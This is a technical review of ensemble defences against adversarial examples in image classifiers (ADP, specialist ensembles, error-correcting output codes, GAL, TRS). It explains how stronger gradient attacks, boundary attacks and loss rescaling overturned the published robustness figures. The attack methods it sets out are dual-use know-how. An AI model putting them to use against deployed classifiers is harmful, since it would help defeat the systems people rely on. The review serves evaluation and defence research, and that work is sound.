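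Disagreement about the wrong class brings a small benefit of its own. Suppose an attack leaves each of three members with probability p on the correct class and moves the remaining probability to a different wrong class in each. The average gives p to the correct class and (1 − p)/3 to each of the three wrong ones, so the ensemble errs only when p falls below 1/4. If the members all moved to the same wrong class, p below 1/2 would be enough. With different wrong classes, the attacker therefore has to lower each member's logit margin by a further log 3, or about 1.1. This makes the attack harder, but only by a fixed amount, and an attacker who can differentiate through the average can also look for a single wrong class that works against all three members.

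### The original evaluation

Pang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20 networks, a small standard design with 20 layers, on CIFAR-10. With β = 0.5, the ensemble's error on clean images was 6.56%, compared with 6.78% for an ensemble of three ordinarily trained networks. The ensemble did better even though its individual members did worse, with errors of 9.3% to 9.9% instead of 8.3% to 8.7%.

They then ran seven white-box attacks on the whole ensemble. Two were the fast gradient sign method and PGD. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD started from the original image instead of a random point, and the momentum iterative method (MIM) adds a running average of past gradients. C&W and EAD trade the size of the perturbation against the loss, and JSMA changes a few pixels at a time. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for PGD, BIM and MIM at ε = 0.02.

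| Attack | Ordinary ensemble | ADP, entropy term only | Full ADP | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 6.1 | 28.2 | 31.0 | 27.8 |
| PGD | 6.6 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 32.8 |
| MIM | 7.4 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 32.7 |

At ε = 0.01, full ADP scored 48.4% under PGD, while the ordinary ensemble scored 23.4%. Pang and colleagues also tested adversarial examples computed on each member against the other members, and found that they transferred less with ADP.

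Most of the measured gain comes from the entropy term. Under PGD at ε = 0.02, it accounts for about 20 of the 24 percentage points, while the new volume term adds fewer than four. Pang and colleagues note that the entropy term alone produces much more diverse predictions than ordinary training because it lets members favor different wrong classes. This diversity may explain the gain, but they also show that the term's effect on the ensemble's prediction resembles label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network to be less certain. A less certain network has a different loss surface, and an attack with few steps may simply increase the loss more slowly.

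BIM, PGD and MIM each took only ten steps of ε/10. C&W and EAD took 1,000.

### Results that looked wrong

Tramèr and colleagues noticed two oddities in these results before running any attack. The first was that ADP beat a state-of-the-art adversarially trained model at ε = 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%. They thought this fairly unlikely for a method that never trains on adversarial examples, and Pang and colleagues had not commented on it in their main text.

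The suspicion was justified, but the comparison mixes two attacks, because 30.4% is ADP's score under PGD and 27.8% is the adversarially trained model's score under BIM. Under PGD, the adversarially trained model did better, with 32.8% to ADP's 30.4%. ADP led by about three points under BIM and MIM, so the result is still odd, but less so. The adversarially trained model was also far from the best available. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) lists a larger, well-known one that kept 44.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the best outside evaluation, at the higher budget of 8/255.

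The second oddity was that BIM tended to do more damage than PGD, although they differ only in that BIM starts from the original image and PGD from a random point near it. The attacks' steps were already too small, and PGD's random start, which normally helps an attacker, probably made this worse. Ten steps of ε/10 are just enough to move a pixel value from the original to the limit of ε. A pixel value that starts on the wrong side of the original can't get that far, and even with perfectly steady gradients, PGD's average change from the original is only three quarters of ε.

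A third result is similarly suspect. With five members instead of three, the ordinary ensemble improved from 23.4% to 37.4% under PGD at ε = 0.01, while the ADP ensemble fell from 48.4% to 44.2%. This might be partly because nine wrong classes don't divide evenly among five members. But if the scores measured robustness well, two extra members would be unlikely to help ordinary training so much and harm ADP.

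The number of attacks tested was weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues observe that BIM, PGD and MIM are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too. They also consider even 1,000 steps rather few for C&W and EAD, which need many steps to tune an internal constant.

### From 48% to zero

Tramèr and colleagues re-tested the strongest ADP ensemble using its released weights and the original evaluation code. They kept the budget at ε = 0.01 and changed one thing at a time.

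Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, so nearly half of the published robustness came from that one setting. The larger step requires no extra computation, and it removes the arithmetical limit because ten steps of 3ε/10 can move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other.

Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps of PGD and to 10% with 250. Further steps made no difference, so PGD had converged. Running the attack three times on each image, from different random starts, lowered accuracy to 7%.

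The remaining images seemed hard for PGD, so Tramèr and colleagues switched to Brendel and colleagues' boundary attack, often called the Brendel–Bethge attack. Twenty steps of this attack reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times on the remaining images reduced accuracy to 0%. The ADP ensemble had no measurable robustness at a third of the usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10.

### How the Brendel–Bethge attack searches

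PGD searches outwards from the clean image and stays within the budget. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, usually far outside the budget, and tries to bring it closer to the clean image while keeping it at the classifier's decision boundary. It succeeds if the final distance is no more than ε.

The attack first finds the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the clean image x and the misclassified one. From the boundary point x̃, it then takes a series of steps δ. Let m be the score of the correct class minus the score of its strongest rival, which is zero on the boundary, and let b be the gradient of m at x̃. Each step solves a small optimization problem:

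minimize ‖x − x̃ − δ‖ subject to m(x̃) + b·δ = 0 and ‖δ‖² ≤ r

Each step minimizes the remaining distance to the clean image, measured in the same norm as the budget. The first condition keeps the new point on the boundary, according to a linear estimate, and the second limits the step to a region where that estimate should hold. Another condition keeps all pixel values valid. Only the limit r needs tuning.

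The idea of following the boundary comes from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced a version that uses only the classifier's final answers and proposes random steps. Brendel and colleagues replaced the random proposals with gradients, which makes theirs a white-box attack. They chose to stay near the boundary because gradients are most likely to be informative there. Two classes are tied at the boundary, so the ensemble's prediction can't be saturated.

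How much it helps to switch from PGD to the Brendel–Bethge attack depends on the network. In tests of six models with carefully tuned settings, the L∞ version of the Brendel–Bethge attack left lower accuracy than PGD on all six when any wrong answer counted. The difference was 0.1 percentage points on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and 14 on an undefended ImageNet network. For ADP, Tramèr and colleagues started the attack from adversarial examples that a 20-step PGD had found at ε = 0.15, fifteen times the budget under test. They acknowledge that the Brendel–Bethge attack did not exist when Pang and colleagues first published. PGD could already be run with more and larger steps, though, and that change accounts for 38 of the 48 percentage points of accuracy that ADP lost.

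### An attack that stopped too early

Tramèr and colleagues blame the original figures on attacks that had not converged. They saw nothing in the objective that seems to encourage gradient masking, and ADP changes only how the networks are trained. The entropy term should, if anything, make masking less likely, since it discourages the near-certain predictions that cause numerical saturation.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, reached the same diagnosis with automatic checks. One check detects gradients that are zero or impossible to compute. Another measures whether the loss fluctuates when the image changes very slightly, a sign of noisy gradients. The original attack on ADP triggered neither. A third check tests whether the best loss so far was still improving by at least 1% of its total range over the last ten steps, and it flagged every image.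 Running the attack for 100 steps cut accuracy on a sample of 100 images from 48% to 0%, and two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size also reached 0%. Pintor and colleagues give 8/255 as their budget for CIFAR-10, but 48% is ADP's published score at a budget of 0.01. If the stronger attacks used the larger budget, their 0% results are less surprising than those of Tramèr and colleagues. The finding that the original attack was still making progress holds either way.

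However, too few steps can't be the whole explanation. The ensemble still classified about 10% of the images correctly after 250 steps, and more steps did not help, although adversarial examples existed for all of them. PGD must have settled at local maxima of the loss where the ensemble was still right. Neither of the two gradient checks would detect members whose gradients are sound but point in different directions. ADP also averages its members' probabilities, and the later MORA re-test examined more closely how this affects attacks. New starting points and a different search method, both ordinary techniques that use the ensemble's own gradients, solved the problem.

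### Attackers without the weights

A defence that fails against a white-box attacker might still stop one who can't see the weights. ADP looks like a good candidate because it is designed to reduce transfer. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested this with attackers who train a substitute network, compute adversarial examples on it and try them on the defence. They retrained ADP with three larger members (56-layer ResNets) and compared it with a single undefended network of the same design. On clean CIFAR-10 images, ADP was slightly more accurate, at 94.3% against 92.8%.

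The weaker attacker trains the substitute on the original images and labels, without querying the defence. Across twelve versions of this attack, ADP classified between 0.1 and 4.4 percentage points more of the adversarial examples correctly than the undefended network did. The stronger attacker sends the training images to the defence and trains the substitute on its outputs, so that the substitute imitates it. When this attacker used all the training data, ADP's accuracy ranged from 17.2 points below the undefended network's to 0.6 points above it. For example, under MIM, when any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, the undefended network's accuracy was 25.9% and ADP's was only 14.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, ADP and the undefended network were about equally accurate overall.

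Mahmood and colleagues had no adequate explanation for the loss on CIFAR-10. Their comparison also lacks an ordinary ensemble of three ResNets, so we can't tell whether the ADP training or simply using an ensemble was responsible. The comparison does show the limits of the original evaluation's transfer tests, which tried one member's adversarial examples on another member. This attacker's substitute instead imitates the ensemble's combined output, and the members' disagreement about the wrong classes did not consistently protect the ensemble against this attack.

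## Members trained on different tasks: specialists and error-correcting codes

ADP's members assign different probabilities to the wrong classes, but they are all trained on the same ten-class task. Training each member on a different task might make them differ more, because a feature that is useful for one task may be useless for another. Researchers have tried this with members trained on only some of the classes, and with members that each perform a single binary classification.

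### An ensemble of specialists

Classifiers tend to mistake adversarial examples made from one class for a few particular other classes. Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, built a defence on this pattern. For each class, they used fast gradient sign examples to find the most common wrong classes, which together accounted for 80% of errors. They then trained one specialist on those classes and another on the remaining classes. With ten classes, the ensemble has 20 specialists and one generalist trained on every class.

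Each pair of specialists splits the ten classes, so exactly ten specialists cover any given class. If all ten and the generalist vote for that class, the ensemble averages those eleven members and gives a confident answer. Otherwise it averages all 21 members, which lowers its confidence, so a system can reject the image as suspicious.

Under this rule, an attacker must pick a wrong class and get the eleven members trained on that class to favour it, but can ignore the other ten. *Adversarial Example Defenses* describes such an attack, which minimizes the squared L2 length of the perturbation plus a penalty for each of the eleven members that doesn't yet favour the chosen class. With target classes picked at random, the attack succeeded on every MNIST image tried, where success also required a confidence above 0.9997, the ensemble's average on clean images. The mean L2 distortion was 3.87,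 compared with 3.65 for a single network at similar confidence, so the 20 specialists increased the distortion needed by only 6%.

If the eleven members had orthogonal gradients and equal margins, the linear calculation would predict an increase by a factor of √11, or about 3.3. An increase of 6% corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.88 between their gradients. This estimate is rough because such large perturbations are well beyond the range where networks are nearly linear, but it suggests that the specialists learned much the same features from their different sets of classes.

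For 33 of the images, the target happened to be a class that the true class is often mistaken for. The specialists should have helped most on these images, but the mean distortion was only 3.06. However, common confusions are probably easier to cause in any network, and there is no figure for a single network on the same 33 images.

### Two combinations of detectors

The same researchers attacked two defences whose parts detect adversarial examples instead of voting on the class. The first, feature squeezing, runs one classifier on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels and a copy smoothed by a median filter. It flags the image if the predictions differ too much. Its inventors reported 99.74% detection accuracy on a mixture of clean and adversarial MNIST images, but the attacks they used were not designed to evade the detector.

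Reducing the colour levels rounds pixel values, which destroys the gradient. The new attack therefore followed the gradients of only the original and smoothed versions, and used the colour-reduced version to check whether an example had escaped detection. It succeeded on every image. On MNIST, the mean distortion was 4.76, which is 23% more than an attack needed against colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.601, less than the 0.945 needed against colour reduction alone. An image that gets a similar wrong prediction in all three versions normally defeats colour reduction too, so the combination can't really be weaker than colour reduction alone. The attack on colour reduction alone must therefore have missed smaller perturbations.

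The second combination joined three detectors designed independently by different groups. One checks the image, one checks the classifier's inner layers, and one checks how unusual the last hidden layer's features are. If any detector flags the image, the system rejects it. To attack all three at once, the researchers added an eleventh class, "adversarial", whose score exceeds all the others exactly when a detector flags the image. A standard attack aimed at one of the ordinary classes then has to avoid all the detectors. On CIFAR-10, the attack's mean distortion rose from 0.11 against the unprotected network to 0.18 against the combined detectors.

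*Adversarial Example Defenses* suggests that transfer between the detectors may explain why combining them helped little. Examples computed against either of the two stronger detectors fooled the weakest one more than 90% of the time, but fooled the other strong detector only about half the time (43% and 51%). Examples computed against the weakest fooled the stronger two only 18% and 21% of the time. The joint attack was still easy, so limited transfer does little to hinder an attacker with access to every gradient.

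### The specialists return

Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, tested a revised ensemble of specialists that rejects any image with a confidence of 0.5 or less. They show that the ensemble's confidence can't go much above 0.5 when its members disagree. With 21 members, it can't exceed 0.5 at all. When members disagree, at most ten of the eleven trained on a class can rank it first. The eleventh ranks another class higher and gives this one at most 1/2, and the ten members not trained on the class give it zero, so the average is at most 10.5/21, or 0.5. The bound doesn't protect against an attacker who makes all eleven agree.

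A white-box attack counted as successful if the ensemble misclassified the image without rejecting it. On CIFAR-10, an iterated attack succeeded 34.2% of the time against the specialists, 45.8% against five ordinary networks and 93.9% against one. On MNIST, the figures were 13.6%, 48.6% and 66.8%.

These attacks were weak. The iterated attack took ten steps, and the others took two. On CIFAR-10 the paper gives the iterated attack an ε of 0.003. If this is the size of one step, as seems likely, ten steps barely reach 0.03, so the attack had the same problem as the original tests of ADP. The untargeted attacks also had the wrong objective. They lowered the ensemble's probability for the correct class, which an attacker can do by making the members disagree. But disagreement leads the ensemble to reject the input, which counts as a failed attack. The 2017 attack avoided this by pushing all the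 relevant members towards the same wrong class.

Abbasi and colleagues knew of that attack but tested it only by transfer. They computed adversarial examples on a second ensemble of specialists and tried them on the first, which failed to reject 26 of 100. Some of the 26 were distorted enough to mislead a person. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the defence either accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one 21.3% of the time, compared with 12.1% for a single network.

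### Giving each class a codeword

Error-correcting output codes divide the classification task further. Each class gets a codeword, a row of zeros and ones, and each member learns to predict one of these bits. The ensemble classifies an image by choosing the class whose codeword differs from the predicted bits in the fewest positions. Dietterich and Bakiri introduced the method in the 1990s to improve ordinary accuracy.

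Here is a code for four classes and seven members.

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Frog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ship | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Member 1 separates cats and dogs from frogs and ships, member 4 separates cats from everything else, and so on. Any two codewords differ in four positions, so the code's minimum distance θ is 4. Suppose the image shows a cat and member 2 gets its bit wrong. The output 0101000 differs from the cat's codeword in one position and from every other codeword in at least three, so the ensemble still classifies the image as a cat. If member 3 is also wrong, the output differs from the cat and dog codewords in two positions each, so the two classes tie. If member 4 is wrong as well, the output is closest to the dog's codeword, and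 the ensemble classifies the image as a dog.

If t bits are wrong, the output differs from the correct codeword in t positions and from any other codeword in at least θ − t. The correct class is certain to win if t is less than θ − t, so the code corrects up to ⌊(θ − 1)/2⌋ wrong bits, which here is one.

This guarantee depends only on how many bits are wrong, and it doesn't limit how many an attacker can flip. Suppose a 16-bit code corrects three errors and each bit is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. More than three bits will then be wrong for only about 0.7% of images. Codes protect messages on a noisy line in this way, but an attacker's perturbation removes the independence, as it does for a majority vote.

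The members' tasks also overlap more than they seem to. The codewords for cat and dog differ only in bits 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the attacker needs to flip three of these to turn the cat into a dog. The members that produce these bits were all trained to give different answers for cats and dogs. Each also separates other classes, but a perturbation that pushes one member toward its answer for dogs may well do the same to the others. Members that treat cats and dogs alike might have been hard to fool in this way, but they don't affect the choice between the two.

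Even if the members' gradients were orthogonal, a longer code would only slowly increase the perturbation an attacker needs. Five wrong bits are enough to make another class win when the minimum distance is 8, and nine are enough when it is 16. If the members are also linear and have equal margins, doubling the distance from 8 to 16 raises the required L2 perturbation from √5 to √9 times that needed to flip one member, an increase of about a third.

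### From 57% to under 5%

Verma and Swami proposed such codes as a defence in 2019, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*. They took their codewords from Hadamard matrices, in which any two rows differ in exactly half their positions, so a 16-bit code has a minimum distance of 8. They acknowledged that coding theory assumes random noise and that adversarial perturbations are not random, but argued that the analogy was still useful. To make errors less correlated, they split the code among separate networks. The 16-bit version used four networks with four bits each, so bits from the same network still shared most of their computation.

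Their decoder is differentiable, unlike one that counts wrong bits. It passes each bit's raw score zᵢ through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function (here tanh, which runs from −1 to 1). For each class, it multiplies the results by the matching entries of the class's codeword, written with −1 in place of 0, and adds the products. It then sets negative sums to zero and divides each sum by the total over all classes to get probabilities.

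Verma and Swami's 32-bit ensemble kept 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at ε = 0.031, compared with 47.0% for an adversarially trained network and 7.0% for an ordinary one. The CIFAR-10 curve ends at about ε = 0.3, but on MNIST the defence kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. That accuracy is impossible against an effective attack, because a budget of 0.5 can turn an image uniformly grey. Verma and Swami noted this effect but did not conclude that their attack had failed.

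Tramèr and colleagues found the reason in the code. After the sigmoids, the program took the logarithm of the decoded probabilities and passed the result to a softmax, the function that normally turns logits into probabilities. The attack's cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. Mathematically, the first logarithm and the softmax cancel, because the softmax of the logarithms of probabilities is the original probabilities.

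On a computer, each step can damage the gradient. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 9, and the usual formula for its slope, 1 − tanh²(z), then gives zero. The attack gets no gradient from that member, although a perturbation could still flip its bit. The logarithm becomes infinite when the decoder sets a class's probability to zero.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm from the function they differentiated, and replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss. This loss is the difference between the best wrong class's score and the correct class's score, and it doesn't flatten out when the network is confident. These changes reduced accuracy to below 20% at ε = 0.031. Accuracy fell to below 5% when they then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and counted any success during a run's 100 steps,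 even if later steps undid it.

Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, broke a similar ensemble with a different attack. Each bit had its own branch, though the branches shared their first six layers. The attack targets a wrong class and repeatedly adjusts the input to improve the raw score of whichever bit is currently furthest from that class's codeword. It never differentiates the decoder, so the decoder can't mask the gradient.

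On CIFAR-10 this attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images, with about 20% more distortion than a standard attack needed against an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues observed that the attack could change one bit while leaving the others almost untouched. The bits were therefore fairly independent, as intended, but flipping enough of them still took little extra distortion. They also refuted the claim that the ensemble gives adversarial examples low confidence. By requiring larger changes in the bit scores, they raised the mean probability of the wrong class to 0.993, above the 0.908 that the ensemble gave the correct class on clean images, while the success rate fell only to 82.7%.

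Working on one bit at a time is not the most efficient method. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, treat the network as linear around the image and calculate the smallest perturbation that moves all the bits together. If J is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the bit scores, the shortest perturbation that changes those scores by a vector d has length

√( dᵀ (J Jᵀ)⁻¹ d )

The matrix J Jᵀ contains the dot products of every pair of gradients, so the size of the perturbation needed depends on the angles between the gradients as well as on their lengths. The attack also chooses the d that makes the ensemble predict the target class with the smallest perturbation. Real networks are not linear, so the attack sometimes has to repeat the calculation, but it needs far fewer steps than earlier attacks.

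### How rounding hides a gradient

Croce and Hein's example showed that saturation is not peculiar to codes and that dividing the logits by a constant can cure it. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out which constant is best. Suppose that an attack multiplies all logits by c before computing the loss. While the image is still correctly classified, the useful part of the gradient, which narrows the gap between the top two logits, is proportional to

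c · (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the top class after the multiplication. When c(1 − p) is tiny, the rounding error can be as large as the gradient itself.

If the logits of two classes differ by 30 and c = 1, the factor 1 − p is about 10⁻¹³. But 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer rounds p to exactly 1. A smaller c makes p less extreme but also shrinks the product c(1 − p), so the best value lies in between, here at about 0.043. This reduces the gap to 1.28 and makes the product about 0.009, a hundred billion times larger than at c = 1. Yu and colleagues recalculate the best c before each step because the logits change during the attack.

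They compared the rescaled loss with ordinary cross-entropy PGD on 15 defended CIFAR-10 networks. One, apparently the network that Croce and Hein had examined, lost 39 percentage points of accuracy. The other 14 lost between 0.6 and 3.2 points. Extreme saturation is therefore rare, at least among single networks.

Rescaling would not have been enough against Verma and Swami's ensemble. It fixes the loss computed from the final class scores, but no gradient reaches the image through a member whose sigmoid has zero slope. The attacks that worked therefore used the bit scores from before the sigmoid.

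### Separate networks for separate bits

Several groups have since tried to improve the code itself. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (Song, Kang and Tay, 2019) trains the members jointly and reports 88.4% accuracy on MNIST under white-box PGD, compared with 79.2% for a 16-bit ensemble of Verma and Swami's type and 0.2% for ADP. *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification* (Gupta and Amin, 2020) chooses codewords by mathematical optimization and uses the same differentiable decoder for prediction and attack to avoid masking. *Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025) learns the codewords from data and reports better robustness than two baselines.

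In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) argued that the earlier ensembles failed because their members shared layers. They trained a completely separate network for each bit, removed the logarithms from the decoder and used attacks based on those of Tramèr and colleagues. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and robust accuracy under PGD with 200 steps at ε = 0.031, both in per cent. The last two columns count an attack as successful if it found an error at any step.

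| Ensemble | Clean | Cross-entropy, last step only | Cross-entropy, any step | Margin loss, any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary networks | 90.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 16 bits, layers shared by four | 88.5 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 16 bits, layers shared by two | 87.5 | 18.6 | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| 16 bits, separate networks | 85.8 | 41.1 | 26.4 | 26.6 |
| 32 bits, layers shared by four | 89.2 | 25.5 | 18.0 | 3.3 |
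| 32 bits, separate networks | 86.6 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 25.0 |
| 64 bits, layers shared by four | 90.2 | 34.1 | 31.3 | 5.6 |
| 64 bits, separate networks | 87.5 | 37.6 | 34.0 | 23.6 |

The 16 separate networks kept 26.4% accuracy under the strongest L∞ attack tested. Accuracy was only 1.4% when groups of four members shared their early layers. Ordinary ensembles of six and 16 networks, which averaged their members' probabilities, fell to about zero. Under an L2 attack with a budget of 1.0, the 16 separate networks kept 27.0%.

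The number of wrong bits helps explain the effect of sharing layers. In the ensembles with shared layers, a successful attack most often flipped as many bits as separate the two closest codewords. That is about twice as many as an error requires, so the members were failing together. With separate networks, the number was usually closer to the minimum needed for an error.

Longer codes should correct more errors, up to three with 16 bits, seven with 32 and 15 with 64. Under cross-entropy attacks that count success at any step, longer codes do look more robust, but this is probably another case of saturation. The decoder adds up all the bits, so the gap between the top two class scores can reach at least 16, 32 and 64 respectively, and a gap of 32 is already enough for the top probability to round to 1. Under the margin loss, which doesn't have this problem, accuracy with separate networks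 falls slightly as the code gets longer, from 26.6% to 23.6%. Philippon and Gagné suggest that the tasks in longer codes are too similar. In their 16-bit code, any two members' tasks differ on at least three of the ten classes, but in the 64-bit code some differ on only one.

Both ensembles have 16 members, so the number of members can't explain the gain over ordinary networks. The different tasks may explain it, but the code members also learned a two-way task with a different loss, a lower learning rate and more than twice as many passes through the data. Philippon and Gagné don't report how hard it is to flip a single member's bit, so each member may be harder to fool on its own than an ordinary network. Adversarially training each member separately raised accuracy further, to about 42%.

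They checked for gradient masking by increasing the budget, and accuracy fell to about zero at ε = 0.08. This rules out the gross failure seen in Verma and Swami's curve, but weaker masking could still inflate the result at 0.031. The difference between the two cross-entropy columns is more worrying. With 16 separate networks, the attack found an error for about 15% of the images and then lost it again. The same gap appears with the margin loss, even though that loss is always higher for a misclassified version of an image than for a correctly classified one. The search must therefore have stepped from higher loss to lower, which suggests that steps of ε/3 were too large and that smaller or shrinking steps might find more errors.

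Philippon and Gagné used only untargeted attacks. They did not target each wrong class in turn, which, combined with repeated random starts, had cut the earlier code ensemble's accuracy under attack from just under 20% to below 5%. They also did not run AutoAttack, the Brendel–Bethge attack or any gradient-free attack. Nobody seems to have published an independent re-test, so 26.4% remains an upper bound that stronger attacks could well lower.

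## Members with different gradients: GAL and TRS

Training members on different tasks separates their input gradients only indirectly, if at all. The √K calculation depends on the angles between those gradients, so several researchers have added the angles to the training loss. The gradient alignment loss (GAL) of 2019 uses only the angles. The transferability reduced smooth ensemble (TRS) of 2021 also penalizes steep losses, and its experiments make it possible to compare the effects of the two terms.

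### The gradient alignment loss

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, start from a network's adversarial subspace, the set of perturbation directions that fool it. An ensemble's shared adversarial subspace contains the directions that fool several members at once. Existing ways to measure this shared subspace are too slow for training or not differentiable, so Kariyappa and Qureshi compare the members' gradients instead. If two members' losses rise fastest in similar directions, a perturbation that fools one will probably fool the other.

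Let c_ab be the cosine between the loss gradients of members a and b. The largest cosine between any two members would be a natural measure of alignment, but gradient descent minimizes a maximum slowly. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore use a smooth substitute, summed over all pairs of members:

GAL = log Σ exp(c_ab)

Training minimizes the members' average cross-entropy plus λ times this term, with λ = 0.5. The substitute only loosely approximates a maximum. Because cosines are at most 1, a pair with a cosine of 0.5 gets only 1.65 times the weight of an orthogonal pair, so training pushes all the cosines down roughly together.

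For five members, which form ten pairs, GAL is 3.30 if all the gradients have the same direction and 2.30 if they are orthogonal. Its lowest possible value is 2.05, when every pair has a cosine of −1/4. The five gradients, scaled to equal length, then add up to zero, and this kind of cancellation can mislead an attack.

GAL also requires a different activation function. The usual one, ReLU, has zero output and zero slope for negative inputs, so many entries of the input gradient are zero, and the products of such entries pass no training signal back to the weights. Kariyappa and Qureshi solved this with leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. They also trained on noisy copies of the images so that the gradients would differ around each image as well as at it.

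### A claim about transfer attacks

Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed robustness only to transfer attacks. The attacker they consider knows the training data and the architecture but not the weights, and computes adversarial examples on a separately trained ensemble of five networks. With ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, the most damaging of five such attacks left an ordinary ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and a GAL ensemble with 50.0%. At ε = 0.09, the lowest accuracies were 3.2% and 11.7%, respectively. GAL also reduced clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%.

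They did not run a white-box attack on the ensemble. Their closest test counted adversarial directions, using sets of 4 to 64 mutually orthogonal perturbations, all equally aligned with the sign of the ensemble's gradient. Fewer of these perturbations fooled a GAL ensemble than an ordinary one. But the test uses the gradient only once, at the original image. If that gradient points the wrong way, the count falls whether or not the shared subspace has shrunk.

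*TRS* later tested GAL against both transfer and white-box attacks. At ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10, a GAL ensemble kept 58.9% accuracy under transfer attacks, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary ensemble. Under white-box PGD with 50 steps, GAL's accuracy was 0.6%. The original claim therefore holds up well, but it gives no reason to trust GAL against an attacker who has the weights.

### Saliency diversification

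In *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries*, Bogun, Kostadinov and Borth (2022) kept GAL's formula but replaced the loss gradient with a saliency map, the gradient of the member's output for the correct class. They argue that this removes the influence of the wrong classes. But if the output is a probability p and the loss is cross-entropy, the change makes no difference. The loss is then −log p, and its gradient, −∇p/p, points opposite to ∇p in every member, so the cosines between members stay the same. The saliency term differs from GAL's only if the output is a logit or the loss is not cross-entropy.

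Unlike Kariyappa and Qureshi, they ran white-box attacks on the whole ensemble. With three small networks on MNIST at ε = 0.3, their method kept 21.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 14.4% for GAL and 2.9% for an ordinary ensemble. The advantage over GAL is uncertain because the standard deviation over five training runs was 14.0 percentage points, which they attribute to one unusually good run. Combining the method with DVERGE, which trains members on one another's weaknesses, gave 54.7% with three members but only 27.4% with five. On CIFAR-10, at about ten times the usual budget, the method scored 2.3% and the ordinary ensemble 1.0%.

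The attacks took ten steps of ε/10, the same inadequate setting as in the first tests of ADP. The table shows a more serious problem. It gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of five-member MNIST ensembles against white-box attacks and against examples transferred from a separately trained ensemble, both at ε = 0.3.

| Ensemble | PGD, white-box | PGD, transferred | MIM, white-box | MIM, transferred |
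|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.6 | 16.7 | 8.5 | 12.6 |
| GAL | 20.4 | 21.2 | 54.6 | 16.7 |
| Saliency diversification | 24.8 | 22.5 | 49.3 | 17.9 |

White-box attacks do more damage to the ordinary ensemble than transferred attacks do, as expected. For the other two ensembles, the transferred MIM examples do more damage than any of the five white-box attacks that Bogun and colleagues ran. The true accuracy of saliency diversification here is therefore at most 17.9%, not 24.8%. This warning sign of misleading gradients appears only in the two ensembles trained to have different gradients. Cancellation is a likely cause, since the training objective favours gradients that sum to zero. The short attack may also have contributed. Later work tested GAL and TRS more thoroughly with MORA, an attack that reweights the ensemble members.

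### Two bounds on transfer

TRS is motivated by the observation that orthogonal gradients at an image are weak evidence of how the members behave a short distance away. *TRS* illustrates this with two decision boundaries that lie very close together even though the members' gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere.

Two members can have perpendicular gradients even when their boundaries nearly coincide. For example, one boundary could be a fine zigzag whose segments rise and fall at 45 degrees, and the other could be the same zigzag shifted so that it falls wherever the first rises. Each member's gradient is perpendicular to its own boundary, so the two gradients are perpendicular to each other except at the corners. Yet the boundaries are never further apart than the height of the zigzag. If that height is tiny, a perturbation that crosses one boundary has to go only a tiny bit further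 to cross the other, and the √2 gain predicted for two linear members disappears.

Such boundaries require gradients that change direction very quickly. A network F with loss ℓ is β-smooth if, for any class y and any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

‖∇ℓ(x₁, y) − ∇ℓ(x₂, y)‖ ≤ β · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

A smaller β means a smoother network, and if β is zero the loss is linear in the input. Finer teeth in the loss require a larger β.

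The researchers prove a lower and an upper bound on the probability that an attack transfers from F to a second network G. In the targeted version, this means that both networks classify the clean image correctly and both give the attacker's chosen class on the perturbed one. The perturbation has an L2 length of at most ε. The lower bound is

(1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)]/(c_G + ε) − [ε(1 − α)/(c_G + ε)] · √(2 − 2S)

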